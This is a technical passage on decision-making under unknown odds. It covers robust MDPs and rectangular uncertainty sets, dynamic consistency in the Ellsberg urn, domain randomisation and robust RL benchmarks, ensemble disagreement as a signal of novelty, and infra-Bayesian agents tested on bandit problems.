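The puzzle becomes a robust MDP if the traveller has no choices and gets a reward of 1 whenever she is at home. The opponent sets the probability of taking each road. The probabilities of the roads leaving each town must add up to one, and so must those of the roads entering it. The second requirement links the opponent's choices at different towns, so the set of allowed probabilities isn't rectangular.

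The opponent wants to keep the traveller away from home for as long as possible. With n towns, the requirement on incoming roads limits her average time to get back home to at most n steps. Her worst-case return is therefore at least 1/(1 − γⁿ), and it equals this only if a complete tour exists. With four towns and γ = 0.9, the worst case is about 2.91 if there is a tour and higher if there isn't. A method that always calculated the worst case quickly would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly. Without the requirement on incoming roads, the set would be rectangular and the opponent could plan one town at a time.

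Researchers have looked for less restrictive uncertainty sets that still allow working backwards. In *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) show that only rectangular sets allow this in general. Some non-rectangular sets also work when the reward doesn't depend on the next state, but then a rectangular set gives the same answers.

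### What independence costs

Suppose a two-stage job pays 10 with probability p at the first stage and 10 with probability 1 − p at the second. The expected total is 10p + 10(1 − p) = 10 for any p. If p is between 0.3 and 0.7, a rectangular opponent sets p to 0.3 for the first stage and 0.7 for the second. Each stage is then worth 3, so the planner values the job at 6. It would therefore choose a sure 7 over a job with an expected total of 10.

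This kind of error can get worse as the number of states grows. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular $L_p$ Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compares a sphere of plausible models with the smallest cube around it. The corners of the cube represent models in which many estimates are badly wrong at once, which is unlikely. A circle fills 79 per cent of the square around it, but a ten-dimensional sphere fills only about 0.25 per cent of its cube. A rectangular planner may therefore guard mainly against the unlikely models in the corners.

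Kumar and colleagues show that the standard hardness proof doesn't apply to sphere-like sets and develop a method for evaluating policies on them, so a designer doesn't always have to use the cube. But the method works only for sets of this shape, and only when they are small enough that every point in them gives valid probabilities.

Another drawback is that the planner may assign no value to learning. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions always leads to a good state and the other to a bad one, but the agent isn't told which is which. An agent that tries one and remembers the result can choose correctly from then on. With γ = 0.9, this guarantees a return of about 4.3, while the best policy without memory guarantees 2.4.

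Now suppose the good action may instead be only slightly better than the other, or no better at all. In the worst case, both lead to the good state half the time, so remembering past results doesn't help, and the guaranteed return is 2.4 with or without memory. Grand-Clément proves more generally that memory cannot improve the guaranteed return if the set is s-rectangular, closed and bounded, and contains every mixture of its members.

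Unlike the Bayes-optimal agent, which tried an unknown slot machine to find out whether it was worth using, the robust delivery robot stays on the main road and so never collects the data that could raise its lower bound for the short cut. Someone else has to collect the data and rebuild the uncertainty set, or the robot needs a separate reason to explore.

### When news reverses the plan

Rectangularity also affects whether a maxmin agent sticks to its plans. In Al-Najjar and Weinstein's example, the chooser holds a ticket on yellow in Ellsberg's urn, which has 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. She plans to bet on black as well, because her lowest chance of winning something is then 2/3, compared with 1/3 if she bets on red.

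Then she learns that the ball isn't yellow, and she may change her bet. If she updates every prior by Bayes' rule, the chance of red is now between 1/3, if all 60 unknown balls are black, and 1, if none are. The chance of black is between 0 and 2/3. She now prefers red, because its lowest chance is 1/3 and black's is 0, so she reverses her plan.

Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, rule out such reversals by requiring dynamic consistency, which means that if one plan will look at least as good as another whatever the next piece of news is, it must look at least as good now. They show that a maxmin agent meets this condition exactly when its set of priors is rectangular and it updates each prior by Bayes' rule. In their paper, a set is rectangular if any allowed probabilities for the next piece of news can be combined with any allowed beliefs after it.

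The urn's set is not rectangular. If there are no yellow balls, "not yellow" is certain, but only a third of the balls are red. If 60 are yellow, "not yellow" has a chance of 1/3, but the remaining balls are all red. A rectangular set must also allow the extremes to occur in other combinations, so it includes an urn that has no yellow balls and in which every ball is red. That changes her first choice:

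| When she chooses | Lowest chance with black | Lowest chance with red | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news, original set (yellow also wins) | 2/3 | 1/3 | Black |
| After "not yellow" | 0 | 1/3 | Red |
| Before the news, rectangular set (yellow also wins) | 0 | 1/3 | Red |

With the rectangular set she prefers red both before and after the news, so her plan is consistent. But she has to ignore that the urn contains exactly 30 red balls. She treats the bet on black or yellow as if it might never win, although it wins on 60 of the 90 balls. The two-stage job lost value in the same way when its planner ignored that p was the same in both stages.

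Epstein and Schneider acknowledge that dynamic consistency may be limiting in some situations. In its favour, they point out that theorists don't agree on how to update a set of priors, and that requiring consistency leaves only one way to do it. Consistency also helps engineers, because a robust plan for a rectangular set can be computed by working backwards and will still be optimal by the same criterion at later steps.

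Another solution is to keep the original set of priors and change how the chooser updates it. Hanany and Klibanoff study such rules in *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (2007). For example, after hearing "not yellow" she could keep only the priors with at least 40 black balls. Black would then have a chance of at least 4/7 and red might have only 1/3, so she would stay with black. But she would have dropped the other priors to protect her plan, not because the news ruled them out. Hill (2020) instead argues that theorists have formalised dynamic consistency wrongly, and that a better version removes the conflict with ambiguity aversion.

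### Averaging over simulators

Robotics engineers often prepare for uncertain conditions without any worst-case calculation. In domain randomisation, they vary the simulator's settings, such as friction, mass or sensor noise, from one training episode to the next. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the objective as

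J(π) = average over ξ drawn from ρ of E[return of π in simulator ξ],

where ξ stands for the physical settings and ρ is the distribution the engineer draws them from. A robust MDP would replace the average over ξ with a minimum.

If the delivery robot trains on simulators with p spread evenly between 0.8 and 0.99, the average p is 0.895. A single short cut is worth 6.85 on average, so the robot takes it. The robust robot, given the same range, takes the main road. The randomised agent treats the engineer's distribution as the true odds, like the Bayes-optimal agents trained on coins.

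Averaging can also produce a cautious agent if the range is wide enough. With p spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.99, the average value of the short cut is only 2.35, so the robot takes the main road. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that a policy trained on very different conditions may be too conservative even on a normal robot. It recommends measuring the robot first and randomising only what is still uncertain. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) similarly reports experiments in which narrow randomisation often improved performance near the standard settings, while broader randomisation could reduce the gains.

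*AgentRobustBench* (2026) extends the technique from robots to language models that use software tools, by training them with noisy text, temporary tool errors and irrelevant tools they could call by mistake.

### A test with a drone

Kim and Sreenath's *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) compared ordinary, randomised and robust training on a simulated drone that had to carry a load on a flexible cable along a looping path. In familiar conditions, the load weighed up to 0.25 kg and the cable was up to 0.5 m long. In the harder test, the load weighed 0.5 kg, the cable was 1 m long, and the random forces on the drone could be twice as strong.

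Their method, RAPO, gives more training weight to simulators in which the current policy does badly. The weight of simulator k is proportional to

ρ(k) · exp(−β · h(k)),

where ρ(k) is its original weight and h(k) is an estimate of how well the policy does there. If β is zero, this is domain randomisation. As β grows, the weight moves towards the worst simulator. For example, if a policy scores 8 in one simulator and 2 in another, and they start with equal weights, then β = 0.2 gives the harder one 77 per cent of the weight. RAPO sets β by limiting how far the weights can move, measured by relative entropy. A second network also makes the training more pessimistic about what happens at each step.

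The errors below are the typical distance between the load and its intended position.

| Training method | Error, familiar conditions (cm) | Error, harder test (cm) | Crashes, harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (PPO) | 7.5 | 18.2 | 40% |
| Domain randomisation | 7.8 | 14.6 | 12% |
| Emphasis on the worst simulators (EPOpt) | 9.1 | 13.9 | 16% |
| Opponent that disturbs the robot (RARL) | 8.4 | 15.2 | 25% |
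| RAPO | 7.6 | 9.4 | 0% |

Domain randomisation prevented most of the crashes that occurred with ordinary training, and RAPO prevented even more, with almost no loss of accuracy in familiar conditions. The two older worst-case methods crashed more often than domain randomisation, so pessimism alone did not explain the improvement. These older methods were also less accurate than ordinary training in familiar conditions, as cautious methods usually are.

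The crash figures are less precise than they look. Kim and Sreenath say they used 20 flights, but 20 flights cannot produce crash rates of 12 or 16 per cent, so they must have averaged the results some other way. Even with no crashes in 20 flights, the true crash rate could be above 10 per cent. The errors also cover only successful flights, which makes the methods that crashed most look better than they should.

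A broader comparison, *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller advantage for robust algorithms. It tested 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms under 220 kinds of disturbance. On a scale where 0 and 100 are fixed reference scores for each task, the robust algorithms' lead fell from 10.3 points under the mildest disturbances to 5.1 under the most severe. The robust group included domain randomisation, and a randomised version of SAC, a standard algorithm, did best when the physics changed. These results support training for varied conditions, but they do not show that planning for the worst case beats averaging.

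In a separate test, a robot arm had to open a drawer without exceeding a limit on strain at its joints. A domain-randomised agent did as well at the task as SPiDR, a method that adds a penalty when randomised models make different predictions about what will happen next. But SPiDR stayed within the joint limit in 84 per cent of episodes, and the domain-randomised agent in none. An agent can therefore score well on a task and still have a serious safety problem, and differences between models' predictions can be a useful warning even for an agent that does not plan for the worst.

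### Someone still has to choose the set

Lehman and colleagues object that a person must set the limits. Their objection applies to the delivery robot, because it takes the main road when the lower bound is 0.8 and the short cut when the lower bound is 0.9.

One partial solution is to use data to set the limits. Confidence regions do this, and so does conformal prediction, which uses errors on past cases to find how large a set must be to contain the next outcome with a chosen probability. *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) also chooses the shape of the set to suit the decision. In one illustration, three sets each contain the outcome 85 per cent of the time, but the one shaped for the decision has a lower worst-case loss. The paper deals with single decisions rather than MDPs. A person still chooses the 85 per cent, and the guarantee holds only if future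 cases resemble past ones.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026) suggests building the set from several plausible models, such as different patterns of customer demand, and all mixtures of them. The set is small if the models are similar and large if they differ, so nobody has to pick a radius ε. Experts may find it easier to discuss which demand patterns are realistic than to decide whether ε should be 0.09 or 0.14, but they can still leave out the pattern that occurs.

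The designer also may not need exact limits. For the single trip, the robot's choice depends only on whether p could be below 0.833. If everyone agrees that p is at least 0.9, disagreement about the rest of the range doesn't matter. If they can't agree whether p is above 0.833, they know to measure it next.

None of this helps with an outcome that nobody put in the model. If the simulator gives a bridge collapse zero probability, so does every distribution within a finite relative entropy of the simulator's, and increasing ε never makes the collapse possible. Other distances can allow for the collapse, but only if "bridge collapsed" is one of the model's states.

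## Learning agents built to recognise unknown odds

The robust delivery robot guards only against possibilities that someone listed for it. An agent might do better if it could notice by itself that it has no good basis for its odds. In 2022, Grau-Moya and colleagues at DeepMind tried to build an agent that detects this from disagreement within a group of neural networks and learns from experience how to react. In 2026, another team built a small agent based on infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which hypotheses can leave parts of the world unspecified. This agent starts with a description of what is unknown and follows a fixed rule of planning for the worst in those parts.

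### Twenty networks and a new colour of marble

In the DeepMind experiment, an agent sees two urns of ten marbles, chooses one, and draws a marble from it. A white marble is worth nothing, a green one +1 and a red one −1. The marbles in the left urn are all the same colour, while the right urn usually holds a mixture. Training and testing had three stages:

1. The researchers trained 20 networks separately, from different random starting points, on urns with only white, green and red marbles. Each network learned to estimate the expected reward from each urn.
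2. They froze those networks and trained another one, the top policy, on urns that could also hold blue marbles. The top policy did not see the marbles. For each urn it saw only the average of the 20 estimates and their standard deviation, which measures how far they disagree.
3. They tested the combined agent on yellow marbles, which none of the networks had met.

The method works because training pushes all 20 networks towards the one right answer for familiar urns but does nothing to make them agree about yellow. Each colour has its own input to the network. Yellow's input was always zero in training, so ordinary training leaves each network's weights for that input at their random starting values.

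For example, three networks might value a yellow marble at 0.6, −0.2 and −0.7. For an urn with four green, two red and four yellow marbles, their estimates are 0.44, 0.12 and −0.08, with a standard deviation of about 0.21. For an urn with one green, one red and eight yellow, the standard deviation doubles to 0.43. The real ensemble's disagreement also grew with the number of yellow marbles, while its average estimate still rose with the number of green ones.

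The researchers trained separate top policies with blue marbles worth −1, 0, 1 or 2. In the test, the left urn held only white marbles, and the right urn held one of the 66 possible mixtures of green, red and yellow. They ran five agents on every mixture, with the marbles listed in 100 different orders, for a total of 33,000 choices for each blue marble value.

Agents whose blue marbles had been worth −1 chose the white urn more often as the number of yellow marbles increased, while agents whose blue marbles had been worth 1 or 2 chose it less often. All of them faced the same yellow marbles, so the difference came from their earlier experience with blue. Agents that had bad experiences with one novelty avoided the next, and those that had good experiences sought it out.

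This differs from a general dislike of variable rewards. A risk-averse agent prefers an urn of ten white marbles to one with five green and five red, although both are worth zero on average. The ensemble can easily value the green and red urn, so the top policy receives no warning. An agent can therefore be indifferent between these two urns and still avoid yellow marbles.

### Hidden urns and a grid world

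In a second version, the agent could not see inside the urns and had 20 draws to find out about them. It always started with the left urn, which is sensible because one draw reveals the colour of every marble there. After that, agents with bad experience of blue mostly stayed with the left urn, and those with good experience chose the ambiguous urn more often. (One sentence in the paper has the cautious agents choosing the ambiguous urn, but the figure's caption and the rest of the discussion have them avoiding it.)

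The researchers also built a grid world, where the agent had 80 steps to collect marbles in a room of 64 squares and could see two squares in each direction. The room started with 20 marbles. The ensemble had trained with green and red marbles, and the top policy had also trained with blue ones worth either +1 or −1. The test introduced grey marbles. Over 200 random starting layouts, the agent trained with blue marbles worth +1 picked up more grey marbles than the agent trained with blue marbles worth −1.

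The wary agent also collected slightly fewer green marbles, because they are harder to reach while walking around both the red and the grey ones. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind shows how AI can deal with uncertainty*, the bold agent picked up more red marbles too.

### What the agent learned about novelty

Grau-Moya and colleagues see the dependence on experience as a strength. A cycling accident may make someone more careful in a car. A rule such as maxmin expected utility can't account for this because it applies the same pessimism everywhere. They describe their agents as no longer Bayes-optimal.

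Whether that description fits depends on where one looks. During training, the top policy maximised average reward, and avoiding disagreement was the best way to do that when blue marbles were worth −1. In effect, it grouped all unfamiliar things together as cases where the committee disagreed and learned their average payoff. Knight would have recognised this method, which insurers use for fires. It gives good guidance as long as new unfamiliar things resemble the old ones. The designer's choice of value for blue marbles therefore determined what the agent would expect from yellow ones.

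The agent still differs from one with a single pessimistic prior. Suppose the experimenter offered a second bet that paid the reverse of whatever yellow was worth. An agent that had merely concluded "unfamiliar marbles are worth −1" would accept it. The top policy cannot reach that conclusion about yellow, because it receives only the size of the disagreement among the 20 networks. The networks would presumably disagree about the reversed bet too, so the agent would turn down both bets, which is the Ellsberg pattern. The researchers did not test such a pair, so this remains a prediction.

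If the top policy could observe the marbles, it might learn to avoid blue and ignore the committee, and then it would have nothing to go on when yellow appeared. Grau-Moya and colleagues warn about this shortcut. Even the 20 separate estimates could reveal which marbles are present, so in the urn experiments they gave the policy only the average and the standard deviation. But a policy that cannot observe its surroundings can learn only one way of responding to novelty, so it cannot take risks with unfamiliar marbles while being cautious with unfamiliar medicines. Grau-Moya and colleagues left that problem for later work.

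### Fixing the response in advance

Other researchers use disagreement within an ensemble as a warning but choose the agent's response themselves. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) trained an ensemble to estimate rewards and then computed a policy robust to the ensemble's uncertainty. The method draws N reward functions from the ensemble and optimises for the k worst.

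Suppose pressing an unfamiliar button is worth 8, 8, 7, 6 and −10 in five draws, and leaving it alone is worth 3 in all five. If k is five, the agent averages all the values for pressing, gets 3.8, and presses the button. If k is two, it averages only the two lowest values, 6 and −10, gets −2, and leaves the button alone. The designer doesn't have to tell the agent which buttons are dangerous, but does determine how cautious it is by choosing k.

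A recent example shows that a "pessimistic" method need not produce a cautious agent. Jeong, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, wanted agents that learn from recorded data to cope with tasks just outside the range of the recordings. Their agent represents each task as a point in an abstract space. The method pushes these points away from the centre to invent more extreme tasks, and an ensemble of learned simulators predicts what would happen in them. The agent then trains on the predictions, giving each imagined step the weight

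w = 1 / (1 + λu),

where u is the simulators' disagreement and λ sets how much disagreement matters. With λ = 2, a step with u = 0.5 gets half weight and a step with u = 4.5 gets a tenth.

The agent averaged higher returns than five rival methods on all eight families of simulated tasks when the task parameters lay beyond the training range. The formula makes the agent learn less from dubious predictions but does not make it treat the actions behind them as bad, so an engineer who wants the agent to be cautious in use would have to add that separately. Jeong and colleagues also aim only to handle more extreme versions of a familiar kind of task, such as a goal placed further away.

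### When the networks agree and are wrong

All these designs depend on the networks in the ensemble disagreeing when they encounter something unfamiliar. This was almost guaranteed in the marble experiments, because each new colour had its own input, which was never used in training. But an unfamiliar object in a camera image appears in the same pixels as everything else, and the networks may all misclassify it as the same familiar thing, much as several Go programs lost to the same ring attack.

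Separately trained networks can also compute almost the same function, even when they start from different random weights and finish with different ones. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found this in networks that work on graphs, such as maps of connected road sensors. Their predictions stayed similar when the data shifted and their errors grew, and using an ensemble there improved the prediction score by less than 3 per cent.

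Larger models may make this worse. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) compared ten groups of networks by averaging the predictions within each group. As the groups grew from 1 to 64 networks, they disagreed less and became worse at telling photographs of house numbers from the kinds of image they had trained on. Averaging itself explains much of this. If the predictions of individual networks scatter independently around some value, averages of 64 of them scatter only an eighth as much. A single large network may behave like an average of many smaller ones inside it. The effect appeared even when the researchers widened small networks trained on handwritten digits.

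That complicates the argument behind the marble experiment. Grau-Moya and colleagues expected high-capacity networks to differ widely on unfamiliar inputs, and their small networks did. Scaling up the networks to make them more capable may also reduce the disagreement that marks an input as unfamiliar.

More training data can also make ensemble disagreement a weaker sign of unfamiliar inputs, according to *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025). The disagreement reflects doubt about which solution fits the data. With enough data, only one solution fits and the doubt disappears, even though there are still inputs that the data never covered.

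The agents in an ensemble can also be right to agree even when the odds are ambiguous. Twenty agents trained on the same simulated coins would all give the conjuror's coin the same 4/6 chance of another win, because its tosses look familiar. Disagreement is mainly a sign of distribution shift, so it doesn't reveal unknown odds in a situation that looks ordinary, such as an Ellsberg urn for an agent that has seen thousands of sealed urns.

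*Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive* (2025) uses "ambiguity" for the start of a sequence, when many of the processes that could have generated the data still fit. Those sequences have an exact Bayesian answer, so the uncertainty is closer to Knight's measurable kind than to unknown odds. The members of an ensemble could all learn that answer and agree on it.

Disagreement is still useful for catching mistakes. *DiscoUQ* (2026) uses how several language-model agents disagree to judge how far to trust their joint answer. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its measures of how the disagreement was structured scored about 0.80, even on questions left out of training. In one comparison, the score was 0.637 with five agents but 0.569 with three, which is not much better than guessing. The questions had right answers, so the scores measure how well disagreement reveals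 errors, not how well it reveals unknown odds.

### Hypotheses that leave something out

Infra-Bayesianism instead starts from the problem that an agent may be too small to represent its true environment as a hypothesis. A robot's world contains people, other machines and the robot itself, so an exact model of it would have to be bigger than the robot. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes the theory as one for agents that initially do not or cannot consider the true environment possible.

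Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, give an example in which two players, Alice and Bob, each assume that the other's strategy comes from some list. A strategy that does well against everything on the list may not be on it. If Bob adopts such a strategy, Alice faces one she had ruled out, even if her list was sensible.

Infra-Bayesianism handles unknown odds with hypotheses that describe only part of the world. Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, give the example "every other bit is a 0", which leaves the remaining bits unspecified. Many probability distributions fit that description, and the agent keeps the whole set. It then chooses as if an opponent called Murphy will pick the worst distribution in the set. This part of the approach is maxmin expected utility.

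An infra-Bayesian agent can combine hypotheses with weights, as a Bayesian does, or without them, and the choice can change what it does. Suppose it is choosing between slot machines worth 0.6 and 0.5, but a meteor may strike, in which case both are worth 0. If it gives the meteor a probability of 5 per cent, the machines are worth 0.57 and 0.475, and it still plays the better one. If it leaves the meteor unweighted, it judges each machine by its worst case, which is 0. It then prefers any action that earns 0.01 whether or not the meteor strikes, such as hiding under a table. A designer who leaves the wrong hypothesis unweighted can therefore cause the agent to give up useful actions.

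### Updating without abandoning the plan

A maxmin agent may reverse its own plan when it hears news, as the holder of the yellow ticket did. Infra-Bayesianism avoids this by storing more than a probability distribution for each possibility. It stores a pair (m, b) and values a plan with payoffs f at

V(f) = min over (m, b) of [ m(f) + b ].

Here m is a list of weights on outcomes, like probabilities except that they need not add up to one, and m(f) is the payoff summed with those weights. The number b is the value that the plan would have earned in branches that the evidence has now ruled out. A weighted sum plus a constant is what mathematicians call an affine function, so the agent's beliefs amount to a set of affine evaluators. When evidence arrives, the agent updates each pair as follows:

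1. It deletes from m the outcomes that did not happen, without scaling up the rest.
2. It adds to b whatever the plan would have earned from the deleted outcomes.
3. It rescales all the pairs together, which doesn't affect the ranking of the options.

Diffractor and Vanessa illustrate this with a fair coin. The agent sees how the coin lands, then says "heads" or "tails". It could be in either of two environments, with no probabilities assigned to them. In COPY, the agent earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, after heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads", and after tails it earns 0.5 whatever it says.

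Before the toss, the best plan is to say "tails" every time. It averages 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so its worst case is 0.5. Naming the correct side every time would average 1 in COPY but 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS.

Now the coin lands heads. Both environments gave that a chance of one half, so the news does not favour either. If the agent considers only what happens next, "heads" and "tails" each earn 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, and it becomes indifferent. The infra-Bayesian agent also counts what it would have earned after tails, which is 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS:

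| After heads, the agent says | Value in COPY | Value in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

It says "tails", as planned.

The same calculation works for the yellow ticket. If y of the 60 uncounted balls are yellow, the chooser's ticket would have won in y cases out of 90, so b is y/90. A bet on black is worth (60 − y)/90 + y/90, which is 2/3 for every y. A bet on red is worth 30/90 + y/90, which is 1/3 in the worst case, so she stays with black. This set of probabilities fixes the number of red balls at exactly 30, unlike the rectangular set in Epstein and Schneider's solution.

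Al-Najjar and Weinstein's complaint still applies, however. Without the ticket, b would be zero and she would bet on red, so a worthless ticket still affects her choice. Infra-Bayesianism allows this so that agents can keep to their plans after learning new information. Whether that trade-off is reasonable depends on whether a decision should be judged as part of a plan or only by what can still happen.

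### An agent with two arms to pull

The team that built the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent in 2026 used very small problems. The agent chooses between two "arms", like the levers of slot machines, and only what it has learned carries over from one pull to the next. To check that the program includes ordinary Bayesian learning as a special case, the team gave the agent a single pair (m, b) with the same hypotheses as a Bayesian agent. The two agents made identical choices in four test environments.

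The infra-Bayesian agent then faces two arms with unknown odds. Arm 1 pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities can change before every pull, in a way that is unknown to the agent and might be adversarial. The agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average payoff of at least 0.4, while arm 1 guarantees only 0.3.

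Each Bayesian agent in this test was certain that the probabilities were at one corner of the allowed range. An agent that believes arm 1 pays 0.7 and arm 2 pays 0.4 will pull arm 1. If the arms actually pay 0.3 and 0.8, it loses 0.5 per pull compared with the better arm. The infra-Bayesian agent can lose at most 0.3 per pull, which happens when the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4.

That is a weak baseline, since a Bayesian with a uniform prior over both ranges would also pull arm 2, expecting 0.6 from it and 0.5 from arm 1. The team acknowledges this and says the point is that a Bayesian's choice depends on a prior, which the ranges don't provide. The infra-Bayesian agent isn't optimal by the test's own measure either, because an agent that pulled arm 2 with probability 0.625 and arm 1 otherwise would have a worst-case regret of only about 0.19 per pull.

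The infra-Bayesian agent would also keep pulling arm 2 even if arm 1 had paid more for a thousand rounds. This is reasonable if someone may be baiting it, because past payments then don't guarantee the next one. But if the probabilities are stable, the agent earns less than an ordinary learner would.

The team also tested Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts 10 dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave an open box containing 1 dollar. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the closed box earns 10α on average and taking both earns 11 − 10α. Leaving the dollar therefore earns more when α is above 0.55, and the agent left it in those cases. But the agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so this test involved no unknown odds.

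### The trap bandit

The most informative test adds a possible disaster. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to find out which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, each pull of the better arm also carries a small chance of a loss of 1,000.

The infra-Bayesian agent gives equal probabilities to the two arrangements of the arms. Unlike the Bayesian agents, it does not assign a probability to the world being risky. Some of the Bayesian agents are greedy, meaning they always pull the arm with the highest expected reward. Others use Thompson sampling, meaning they pick a hypothesis at random according to its probability and act as if it were true.

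| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Prior that the world is risky | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.99 | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 0.99 | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
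| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The regrets imply the length of a run and the chance of disaster. In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 to the regret, so a regret of 40 means 100 pulls. In a risky world, the highest regret is 960, or 9.6 for each of 100 pulls. If c is the chance of losing 1,000, the trapped arm is worth 0.7 − 1,000c per pull and the other arm 0.3, so a difference of 9.6 means c is 1 per cent.

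The badly informed Bayesian pulls the trapped arm until the first catastrophe, when it loses 1,000 and learns that the world is risky, and then it stops. With a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe per pull, 63 per cent of such runs would include one within 100 pulls, close to the 65 per cent in the test. The median regret of 609.6 corresponds to about 64 pulls of the trapped arm.

Regret here measures the expected loss from each pull, not the actual outcome. It is therefore highest in the lucky runs, where the agent pulled the trapped arm all 100 times and the trap never went off.

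With the correct prior of 0.99, the greedy Bayesian gets the same results as the infra-Bayesian. The prior doesn't have to be nearly so accurate, though. If q is the agent's probability that the world is risky, the better-paying arm is worth

0.7 − 10q,

which falls below the other arm's 0.3 when q is above 0.04. Any Bayesian who started with a probability of 5 per cent or more would have begun just as cautiously as the infra-Bayesian. The test compares a prior far below that threshold with one far above it, and someone who knew nothing about the risk might well have picked one half.

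In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian's caution makes it forgo 39.6 in reward in the median run, compared with 0.4 for the greedy Bayesian. It learns which arm gives the higher reward, then avoids that arm because any trap would be there. It never discovers that there is no trap, because it could only find out by pulling that arm. When 1 per cent of worlds are risky, the avoided arm is worth an average of 0.6 per pull, even after accounting for the chance of losing 1,000. This is twice as much as the arm the infra-Bayesian prefers.

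Neither agent is better in general. Caution earns more money on average if more than 4 per cent of worlds are risky, and less if fewer are. The case for the infra-Bayesian agent applies when nobody can say whether the share of risky worlds is above or below 4 per cent, and when a large loss is much harder to bear than a steady small one.

A test this small can show that the theory can be implemented as a program and that the agent's choices differ from a Bayesian's in the expected way. It can also refute the idea that learning alone is always enough to overcome a bad prior, because one counterexample is sufficient. It doesn't show how often real priors are this bad, or whether the unusual update rule helps, since the team compared the agent only with Bayesians and not with a simpler maxmin agent that updates each prior separately. The infra-Bayesian agent also had a reason to avoid the arm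 with the higher reward only because the team had included the trap among its hypotheses.

### Scaling up

The 2026 agent works only with few hypotheses and a limited number of possible outcomes. Its builders have not yet extended it to decisions with several steps, and tasks with continuous states, such as driving, are further off. Larger problems may need different algorithms, and theorists have begun working out which problems have fast ones.

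Kosoy and Pathak study robust bandits. At the start, an adversary secretly picks a hypothesis, which gives a set of allowed probability distributions for each arm. In every round the learner picks an arm, the adversary picks any allowed distribution for it, and the learner sees the outcome. The learner has to discover which distributions are allowed, whereas the two-arm agent knew this from the start.

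They compare the learner with someone who knows the limits but not what the adversary will do within them. If V* is the best average reward that such a person could guarantee, the regret after T rounds is

T × V* − (the learner's expected total reward).

This standard is easier to meet than comparison with the best arm. In the two-arm problem, V* is 0.4, so an agent that always pulls arm 2 has no regret, even if arm 1 would have yielded 0.7.

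A simplified version of their algorithm combines pessimism with exploration. It plays one arm for a block of rounds, averages the outcomes, and widens its estimate of what the adversary can do only if the average falls outside that estimate. It first tries any arm for which it has no estimate, and otherwise plays the arm with the best worst case. Because the estimate starts out too narrow, the worst cases look better than they are, and the learner tries arms that a fully cautious agent would avoid. If an arm does worse than estimated, the estimate widens and the arm's estimated worst case falls, so the learner has less reason to choose it. The robust delivery robot had no such reason to test its short cut.

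For problems in which the reward and the limits on average outcomes are linear, Kosoy and Pathak give a polynomial-time algorithm whose regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds. With 100 times as many rounds, its guaranteed total regret is about 10 times larger, so the average shortfall per round is about 10 times smaller. No learner can do much better on these problems. Kosoy and Pathak also show that several small generalisations are NP-hard, so this class is close to the limit of what a fast algorithm can handle.

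## Language models choosing between known and unknown odds

The infra-Bayesian agent plans for the worst case because its designers programmed it to. Large language models have no such programmed rule. They learn mostly by predicting text, and then from people's ratings or from problems with checkable answers. Yet when researchers have offered language models an Ellsberg choice between two urns, most of the models have picked the urn with known odds almost every time.

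### Accurate with known odds, cautious with unknown ones

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested openly available models from three families: Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3. All but one have 4 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Some are reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, and Qwen3 can run with this "thinking" on or off.

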